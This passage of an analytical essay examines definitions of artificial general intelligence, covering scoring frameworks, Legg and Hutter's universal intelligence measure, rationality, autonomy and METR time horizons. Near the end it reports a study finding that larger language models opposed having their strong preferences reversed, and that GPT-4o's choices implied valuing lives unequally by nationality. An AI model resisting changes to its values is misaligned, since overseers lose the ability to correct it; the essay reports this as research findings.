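Someone also has to score the system on each property. Suppose two judges agree 90 per cent of the time about whether a system has any given property, and their disagreements about different properties are independent. They will agree on all four properties about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). With ten properties, they will agree on all of them about 35 per cent of the time.

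Real judges' disagreements may not be independent. Agreement on all four properties could be as high as 90 per cent if the judges always disagreed about the same systems, or as low as 60 per cent if they never disagreed about more than one property of a system. Judges may also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Under a definition that requires all four properties, two judges who agree that a system can't reason about ethics will both reject it, even if they disagree about whether it is self-aware.

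### *Levels of AGI*

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, began with nine earlier definitions or related ideas. These ranged from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, to a claim that the best language models of 2023 were already AGI. The comparison led them to six principles for a good definition:

- Capabilities, not processes. A system need not think as humans do, or be conscious.
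- Generality and performance. Doing many things is not enough if the results are unreliable.
- Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
- Potential, not deployment. A demonstration of the ability is enough, even if law or cost keeps the system out of use.
- Ecological validity. Test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
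- A path, not a single endpoint. The definition should mark stages on the way to AGI and beyond.

Under the first principle, a system doesn't need phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience) to count as AGI. The third principle does require a modest kind of self-awareness, because a system needs some information about its own limits to ask for help at the right times.

The resulting grid classifies systems by performance and generality. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy on a separate scale. The table gives their approximate ratings from 2023.

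| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
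| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system qualifies for a level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT "Emerging" because it was still weak at most tasks, including mathematics, although it wrote short essays and simple code at the "Competent" level. They suggest that "Competent AGI" best matches what many earlier authors meant by "AGI".

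The framework counts how many tasks a system passes. Superhuman chess doesn't compensate for poor essays, but every failed task counts equally. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include, whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent without performing consistently on everything. Two testers who both follow the framework could therefore disagree about whether a system that passes 92 per cent of the tasks qualifies.

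The percentiles are more demanding than they look. If the tasks include specialist work such as drafting contracts and writing software, few people would reach the median of skilled adults on most of them, because someone of average ability in one profession is seldom as good at another as the people who practise it. The standard also depends on whether the humans may use tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where the useful comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids.

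### *A Definition of AGI*

Hendrycks and colleagues supply the list of tasks that *Levels of AGI* lacks. They take it from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which grew out of more than a century of factor analysis. This statistical method groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in starting from a theory that predates the dispute about AGI, because a developer whose system fails at memory can't quietly remove memory from the list.

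The theory only partly determines the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how sixteen broad human abilities in one version of the theory became ten machine domains. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, but kept vision and hearing. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

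| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
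| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, so there is no newer official score. Anyone may grade a system, because the definition specifies tasks rather than one fixed set of questions. This keeps it from becoming outdated as particular tests do, but it also makes the result depend on the grader's judgement.

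Even with equal weights, the total score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. In the list of sixteen abilities, storing and retrieving long-term memories is a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains, which together carry 20 of the 100 points. If they had kept it as one of nine equal domains and averaged GPT-5's two memory scores, the model's total would have been 61 per cent instead of 57.

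A different view of the body has a much larger effect. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives sensory and motor ability half the weight, citing evidence that the body is central to human cognition. Its formula for generality is:

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Each score is 0, 0.5 or 1. A program with full marks for every cognitive ability and none for sensory and motor ability gets 0.5. Hendrycks and colleagues give motor skills and touch no weight because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

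Critics have concentrated on the averaging. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 per cent on speed gets nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything from one session to the next. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary mean with a family of means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p falls, the weakest domains count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the even stricter harmonic mean when p is −1. GPT-5 scores 58, 16 and 0 per cent on these three means respectively (Fourati's ordinary mean is a point above the total in the table).

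The middle figure, 16 per cent, needs caution because it depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger would still mean almost no memory, but it would roughly double the result.

Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 per cent for GPT-5. In support, he notes that GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, depending on the model version. This is weak evidence, because percentages on tests with different scales need not match, and the average depends on the range of p he chose.

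His objection affects the progress score much more than the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100 per cent, which requires full marks in every domain. The definition is therefore conjunctive, and replacing the mean with the geometric mean or the minimum would not change which systems qualify. How the scores are combined matters when someone reads 57 per cent as more than halfway to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 per cent could have no long-term memory. They recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores.

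### Whether a true AGI could fail the test

The threshold of 100 per cent creates a different problem. Treating that score as sufficient for AGI is fairly safe, because a system with full marks in all ten domains would have very broad abilities. Treating it as necessary too is harder to defend, because it is easy to imagine an AGI that scores below 100 per cent.

The informal definition uses well-educated adults as the standard, but many of them would presumably score below 100 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this score represents mastery of everything tested, rather than merely having a college degree. A historian who has been blind from birth would lose most of the points for visual processing, even though she is generally intelligent.

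Other counterexamples come from machines with an unfamiliar design. An AI might have four separable parts that are each rather stupid alone but together can discuss any subject and learn any job. An examiner who tested one part, or disconnected the part that stored its memories, would give the AI a low score. The score would depend on which parts the examiner counted as the system and which as outside aids.

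Hendrycks and colleagues call some workarounds in existing models "capability contortions", meaning that a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. One is to give a model a huge amount of text every time because it cannot remember earlier sessions. Another is to have it search a database because its recall is unreliable. They do not accept these as substitutes for memory, although people also rely on notebooks and diaries and are not usually considered less intelligent for it. But they tested GPT-5 in a mode that can write out intermediate steps before answering, which arguably uses skill with language to make up for weak reasoning.

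*A Definition of AGI* supports a partial reply. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the long-text workaround because it is expensive and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also suggest that a genuine memory might be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model as it learns. On this view, a separable part is acceptable if it works properly as memory, so the AI with four parts could pass if the examiner tested all of it. This reply still gives no general rule for telling a part from a workaround. High cost can't be the rule, because training a language model is expensive too.

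Aguilera Briones also points out that the definition leaves out autonomous action but doesn't specify whether performing well only when prompted is enough. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, has since based his arguments on ten other requirements that he set out in a bet, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

### Whether the choice of traits expresses values

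Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI always depend on assumptions about what is valuable. They treat intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Health" is another example, since calling a person healthy describes the body's condition and also approves of it. To define such a concept, people must decide its boundaries and how to measure it, and in doing so they judge which behaviour is desirable. AGI is also something people want to build, and what is worth building is a political and ethical question. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values, and warn against treating it as a purely technical matter.

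They find such judgements in many places. A definition that counts only economically valuable work gives less importance to everything else people do. Testing one system at a time assumes that intelligence belongs to individuals rather than groups. Many researchers also define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. A system that is intelligent in this sense may be unable to question what its designers want, and whether to build such systems is a question of values.

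*Levels of AGI* is a useful test because Morris and colleagues present it as a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best language for assessing risk may not be the best one for measuring progress, and that assessing risk requires a view about which risks matter most. They also say the paper does not explain why it excludes physical tasks. This criticism is slightly unfair but largely right. Morris and colleagues note that most definitions concern non-physical tasks and that robots lag behind other AI, but neither fact shows that physical skill is irrelevant to general intelligence.

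Definitions of AGI can give abilities different weights even when they rest on the same evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* start from the same theory of human abilities, but Hendrycks and colleagues give motor skill no weight, while *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* puts half the weight on sensory and motor ability together. Evidence that the body matters to human thought might justify giving these abilities some weight, but it can't show that the right amount is exactly half, because that depends on what the authors want to measure.

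Other choices have reasons that don't depend on anyone's politics, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give an example in a footnote. Nobody yet knows whether a machine needs human-like processes to achieve human-like results. Definitions should not settle open factual questions, so a definition of AGI should neither require such processes nor rule them out. People with very different ideas about the future of AI could accept this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that debates about AGI often go beyond this neutral position for practical reasons. That is true, but it doesn't make the neutral position a value judgement about society.

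Values help determine the purpose of a definition of AGI, but some definitions serve a given purpose better than others. If the purpose is to forecast unemployment, it is a factual question whether breadth, reliability or autonomy best predicts which jobs machines will take over. A definition that ignored reliability would probably predict this badly, whatever its author valued.

The argument is strongest for traits that an author includes because a system ought to have them. Of the four properties, ethical reasoning is the most likely example. An author may include it in the hope that nobody will build or celebrate a powerful machine without it. That hope is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that a machine needs ethical reasoning to be generally intelligent.

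## Rationality as a condition

Rationality probably belongs in a definition of AGI more than the other three properties do. A system that drew bad conclusions and acted against its own goals on every subject would hardly seem intelligent. But people use "rational" in several senses, and a system can be rational in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of "rational"

Economists usually mean that an agent's preferences are coherent. Their standard account comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s set out conditions, or axioms, for preferences between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which compares language models' choices with people's, uses four axioms:

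- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

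An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The axioms don't limit what the agent wants, so someone who cares only about collecting bottle tops can satisfy them.

An agent with incoherent preferences can lose money. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader swaps it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $1 each time. The agent has lost $3 and holds A again, so the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if the agent meets such a trader and fails to notice the pattern. An agent that remembers the last cycle can refuse to trade, even if its preferences are still cyclic.

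"Rational" can also mean good at achieving one's goals. Being rational in this sense doesn't guarantee success, because luck plays a part. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagine a game with twenty ten-dollar notes. A questioner points to each note in turn, and the player gets it by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth round. By then "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, and only a player who hasn't seen the pattern is likely to survive. This kind of rationality therefore means choosing what is most likely to succeed, given what the agent knows.

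Philosophers often use "rationality" to mean responsiveness to reasons. Someone who is rational in this sense changes her beliefs when the evidence changes, and may also give up a goal. For example, a man who has spent years trying to impress his dead father might come to see that the effort is pointless. He would have to question the goal itself, since his preferences may have been coherent and his methods effective. Whether such reflection would also make an agent moral is a separate dispute.

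The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out that real agents have limited time, memory and information. On his account of bounded rationality, an agent can be rational without finding the best option. For example, someone looking for a flat may sensibly take the first one that meets her requirements, because viewing every flat in the city would take more time than finding a better one is worth. Even a chess engine needs shortcuts, because no computer can examine every possible continuation of a game.

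### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned success at reaching goals into a formula. Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser's working definition closely resembles theirs. At each turn, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward depends on the environment. In one it might be winning at chess, and in another guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

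The agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π (pi) is the agent, understood as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is a single environment.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
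- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3. Their weights are 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and 2⁻³ = 0.125.

| Environment | Weight | Broader agent's reward | Narrower agent's reward |
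|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (K = 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Complex (K = 3) | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

The narrower agent scores higher even though it achieves nothing in the complex environment and the broader agent achieves something in both, so a high score does not necessarily indicate breadth.

With infinitely many environments, a single success counts for much less. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which would score very low because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation would score higher. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score still depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

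Legg and Hutter's first reply is that some environments must count more than others, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes the problem this creates for picking test environments at random. If all environments were equally likely, each would have zero probability of being picked, while under Legg and Hutter's weights an environment with K = 1 would be picked half the time.

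Their other reply appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want a test that, on average, rewards agents for expecting the simpler pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

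*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) also raises the issue that weighting environments by complexity is different from weighting them by difficulty. An extremely complex environment can give the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence because Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of a hypothesis about the world, not how easy it is to earn a reward in it.

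A more serious problem is that an environment's complexity depends on the "reference machine", roughly the programming language used to describe it. Changing the machine alters complexities by at most a fixed number of bits. That is harmless for many purposes, but ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment where one first move brings the full reward forever and another brings nothing forever. If the reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, any agent that makes the good move scores above 0.999 and any agent that makes the bad one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

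Leike and Hutter, one of the measure's creators, prove that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. On another machine, AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on the original machine, scores near the minimum. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their main proofs unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to single out a natural one. The formula alone is therefore not enough to determine which of two agents is more intelligent, though this doesn't refute the informal definition.

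*Intelligence via ultrafilters* avoids the weights by having each environment vote for the agent that earns more reward there, however small the margin. In the example above, each agent gets one vote. With infinitely many environments, a voting rule can combine the votes fairly without letting one environment decide every result. However, any such rule relies on a mathematical object that exists but that nobody can write down, so the method is useful for proving theorems but not for testing machines. Legg and Hutter's formula is also hard to use in practice, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) offers a workable substitute.

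### Whether general intelligence requires rationality

A supporter of the four-property definition could defend rationality as a necessary condition with a short argument:

1. A generally intelligent agent is able to achieve its goals in many kinds of situation.
2. An agent is able to do this only if it is rational.
3. Therefore, a generally intelligent agent is rational.

The first premise is reasonable as long as it concerns ability. A severely depressed person may pursue very few goals without becoming less intelligent. The second premise is harder to assess because its truth depends on what "rational" means.

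If rationality means having fully coherent preferences, the premise that people are rational is false. The economist Maurice Allais showed this with a pair of choices. In the first, people can take a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, they can take an 11 per cent chance of one million or a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people prefer the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second, and these preferences are not coherent.

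These preferences violate independence. Each choice can be described as a lottery with 100 tickets. In the first choice, 89 tickets pay a million under either option, and in the second the same 89 pay nothing under either option. The options differ only in what the other 11 tickets pay, and that difference is the same in both choices. The safer option pays a million on all 11, while the riskier option pays five million on ten of them and nothing on one. Someone who satisfies the axiom must therefore prefer the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

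People who make Allais's choices are still generally intelligent. Allais considered the choices reasonable and thought the axiom was wrong. The premise could require only that preferences be mostly coherent. The money pump argument supports this weaker requirement, since an agent that anyone could exploit on every subject would achieve little. But then someone has to decide how much incoherence is acceptable.

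If "rational" means good at achieving one's goals, the second premise is true but adds little to the first. Requiring rationality would then be almost the same as requiring general intelligence, so anything new in the definition would have to come from its other three properties.

General intelligence seems to require responsiveness to reasons for belief, because an agent that ignored evidence would soon fail in unfamiliar situations. It is less clear that general intelligence requires responsiveness to reasons for changing goals. A machine could conceivably invent medicines, run companies and write novels, all to serve a goal it never reevaluates.

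The psychologist Keith Stanovich separates intelligence from rationality on empirical grounds. He argues that intelligence tests measure how well people can reason, but largely don't measure whether they are inclined to reason well, for instance by looking for evidence against their own opinions. In experiments with university students, Stanovich and Richard West found that several biases, including the tendency to favour one's own side of an argument, had little connection with cognitive ability. This is good evidence that very intelligent people can be irrational in particular ways, but it does not show that someone could be intelligent with hardly any rationality, because university students presumably all have a fair amount.

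Rationality is also not sufficient for general intelligence. A chess engine chooses moves that suit its goal extremely well, but only in chess. Coherence is even easier to achieve. A program that always prefers the option whose name comes first alphabetically has complete and transitive preferences over all named options.

### Adaptation with limited resources

Some definitions make bounded rationality central to intelligence by treating intelligence as adaptation. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines general intelligence as the ability of an information system to adapt to an open environment with limited computational resources. A system adapts if its internal state changes and its performance tends to improve while conditions are fairly stable. In an open environment, the range of problems is not fixed in advance, and patterns the system has learned may stop holding. Xu expects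 an AGI to follow further principles but leaves them unspecified because researchers disagree about them.

On this account, a calculator has no intelligence because it can't learn. The same is true of a program that solves hard problems by trying every possible answer, since its programmers told it what to do. Xu holds that a typical machine-learning system shows intelligence during training but not when people test it afterwards.

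The four-property definition does not mention learning, so it is unclear whether a calculator meets its rationality condition. A calculator's conclusions are sound, but only about arithmetic. A defender of the definition can reply that being rational about every subject requires learning in practice, because an agent with limited knowledge will eventually meet something new.

Xu disagrees with Legg and Hutter about resource limits. Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, and would accept even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well. Xu holds that every intelligent system has limited resources, even in theory. AIXI, which no computer could run, is therefore the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's measure but not intelligent at all by Xu's definition. Xu's account is close to an earlier one by the AI researcher Pei Wang,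 who requires a system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Xu's broader definition, of intelligence rather than general intelligence, requires only that a system's resources be limited, so ordinary machine learning can qualify.

Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also defines intelligence as adaptation, and objects that Legg and Hutter assess software by itself. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and on its surroundings, including the people who judge the result. Bennett therefore compares whole systems, and considers one more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. He also values learning from few examples and using little energy.

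This comparison needs no weights, but it often can't rank two agents. If completing a task means earning a reward of at least 0.5, each agent in the two-environment example completes one task that the other fails, so neither is more adaptable. If 0.4 is enough, the broader agent is more adaptable. For Bennett, an AGI adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which means it can plan and carry out useful experiments. He thinks this requires autonomy, so his standard for adaptation includes another of the four properties.

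Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, combines rationality and learning in three nested levels:

- Immediate intelligence comes from the mind of a rational agent, which chooses the best actions given its sensations, memories and goals.
- Cumulative intelligence adds learning throughout the agent's life.
- Full-spectrum intelligence adds other abilities found in humans, including self-awareness, imagining possible futures, using language and pursuing a broad range of goals.

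A chess engine has a narrow form of immediate intelligence. A language model that stops learning after training falls short of cumulative intelligence, although Rosenbloom counts such training as approximating lifelong learning. He treats the levels as ideals that real agents approximate, so people who make Allais's choices do not refute his account.

Rosenbloom's account differs from the four-property definition in making rationality the foundation of every level, while self-awareness and generality appear only at the top. He admits that the list for full-spectrum intelligence is somewhat ad hoc. An earlier definition he used in teaching is closer to a plain list, describing intelligence as the capabilities that enable a system to be general, literate, rational, autonomous and collaborative.

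### Experiments on language models' preferences

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models' choices are coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

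They then gave every outcome an average utility *m* and a spread *s*, which represents how much the model's valuation varies. The probability that a model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) ÷ √(s(x)² + s(y)²))

The function Φ converts the difference into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the averages are equal, and approaches 1 when x's average is much higher than the other, relative to the spread.

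This formula tended to fit larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the money pump, whereas random answers would form one a quarter of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

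These results are striking because nobody designed the systems to have a utility function. However, the method makes the models' preferences look more complete than they may be, because a model that could not compare two outcomes still had to choose one. Mazeika and colleagues used the confidence and consistency of the answers as a proxy for completeness.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject. The paper's subtitle nevertheless refers to "a utility-behavior gap", since a ranking can predict a model's answers without motivating what it does.

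Two later papers question whether a single ranking is enough. Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this with a stricter form of transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Models broke this rule in ways the paper does not attribute to sampling noise. One of them was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which answered dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare.

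This is evidence against a single ranking with equal noise everywhere, but it is less decisive against *Utility Engineering*. The newer paper states that all models of this general type obey the stricter rule, but that is not true when some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose A and B have average utilities of 2 and 1 with almost no spread, while C has an average of 0 and a spread of 10. The formula above then gives A over B nearly every time, B over C 54 per cent of the time and A over C only 58 per cent, so the stricter rule fails even though there is just one ranking.

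Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested amounts instead of rankings. They asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay 12 dollars for one item and 5 for another, she should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus 7 dollars. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because a model can rank things consistently and still be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. The models were also judging someone else's preferences, so the results are better evidence about their reasoning than about any goals of their own.

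*Utility Engineering* itself reports a sign of incoherence in GPT-4o. When the model chose between 1,000 dollars immediately and other sums up to five years later, its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. People often discount the future in the same way, which can make them reverse their plans. Someone may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, but also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Thirty days later, she will want the 100 dollars immediately instead. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise instead that the curve gives considerable weight to the distant future.

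Coherent preferences can also be appalling. In the same study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Someone who tested only for coherence would not count this preference against the model's rationality.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The question gave no reason for the change, so this result doesn't show that the models fail to respond to reasons. A person who values honesty would also dislike the idea of no longer valuing it, but might still listen to a good argument.

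## Autonomy as a condition

An agent can pursue a goal rationally whether it chose the goal or someone else assigned it, so including autonomy in the definition of AGI adds a requirement beyond rationality. But people use "autonomy" for several kinds of independence, and a system can have one kind without the others.

### Four kinds of autonomy

Operational autonomy means carrying out a task without human help or supervision. A simple robot lawnmower has it. Once the owner has laid a wire around the lawn, the machine drives in straight lines, turns when it meets the wire or an obstacle, and returns to its dock to recharge. It can do this all summer while the owner is away.

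The mower follows the same rule on every lawn, so it doesn't choose its means. A navigation app chooses its means when it directs a driver around a traffic jam. It may also set intermediate goals, such as reaching a particular bridge, but the driver chooses the destination.

Goal autonomy means setting or revising one's own goals, rather than pursuing goals given by others. The driver exercises it if she decides to skip her meeting and visit her sister.

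Biologists often use "autonomy" to mean self-maintenance. A living cell, for example, continually makes its own parts and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. *A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes this from goal-directedness and agency. A self-maintaining system is goal-directed if it tends to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to survive, even without a designer's instructions or a conscious intention. To be an agent, it must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of events that have not happened yet.

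| Case | Works unaided | Chooses means | Sets its own goals | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot lawnmower | Yes | No | No | No |
| Navigation app | Yes, once it has a destination | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Barely | Disputed | Yes |
| Healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium's choice of means is very limited. It either swims straight ahead or tumbles into a random new direction, and it tumbles more often when conditions get worse (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026, *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*).

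Nobody would call the mower or the bacterium generally intelligent, so neither operational autonomy nor self-maintenance is sufficient for AGI. This shows that autonomy adds no breadth by itself, but it doesn't refute the four-property definition, which also requires three other properties. Both that definition and OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous systems" need to specify which kind of autonomy they require.

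### The autonomy scale in *Levels of AGI*

Morris and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy by how a person and an AI system divide the work. The last column gives the level of general AI at which they expect each arrangement to become practical.

| Level | Division of work | Example | General AI needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
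| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | None, since narrow AI is enough |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising documents | Emerging |
| 3: Collaborator | Both work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training with a chess program | Competent |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, while the person guides it or does subtasks | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert |
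| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that works by itself | Exceptional or superhuman |

Morris and colleagues separate this scale from capability because greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but does not require anyone to use them. Even if cars could drive themselves perfectly, people would still drive to learn or for pleasure, and might have to take over when the sensors failed. Similarly, the developers of an AGI could choose not to let it act by itself, or to let it do so only in some settings. Each level of autonomy also has its own risks, from loss of skill when people rely on a tool to the concentration of power when AI systems act as agents. Morris and colleagues therefore conclude that "AGI is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

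Separating autonomy from capability is convincing where autonomy means permission. A hospital that forbids an AI system to prescribe drugs does not make the system less capable. But autonomy can also mean ability. A system that loses track of every project after an hour cannot work as an agent, even if its owner permits it to. Morris and colleagues partly recognise this, since they expect the top three levels of autonomy to work well only if the system has abilities such as knowing when to ask for help. If the four-property definition requires operational autonomy, it should require the ability to work without supervision, so that a system doesn't stop being AGI when someone starts supervising it.

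Even the top level doesn't require goal autonomy. A personal assistant could arrange someone's travel, finances and medical appointments for years without supervision, while always serving that person's goals.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a widely used measure relevant to operational autonomy. METR times people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50 per cent probability. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed at about half the tasks that take people two hours. The model may need only minutes, so the horizon is not the length of time it can run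 unsupervised.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

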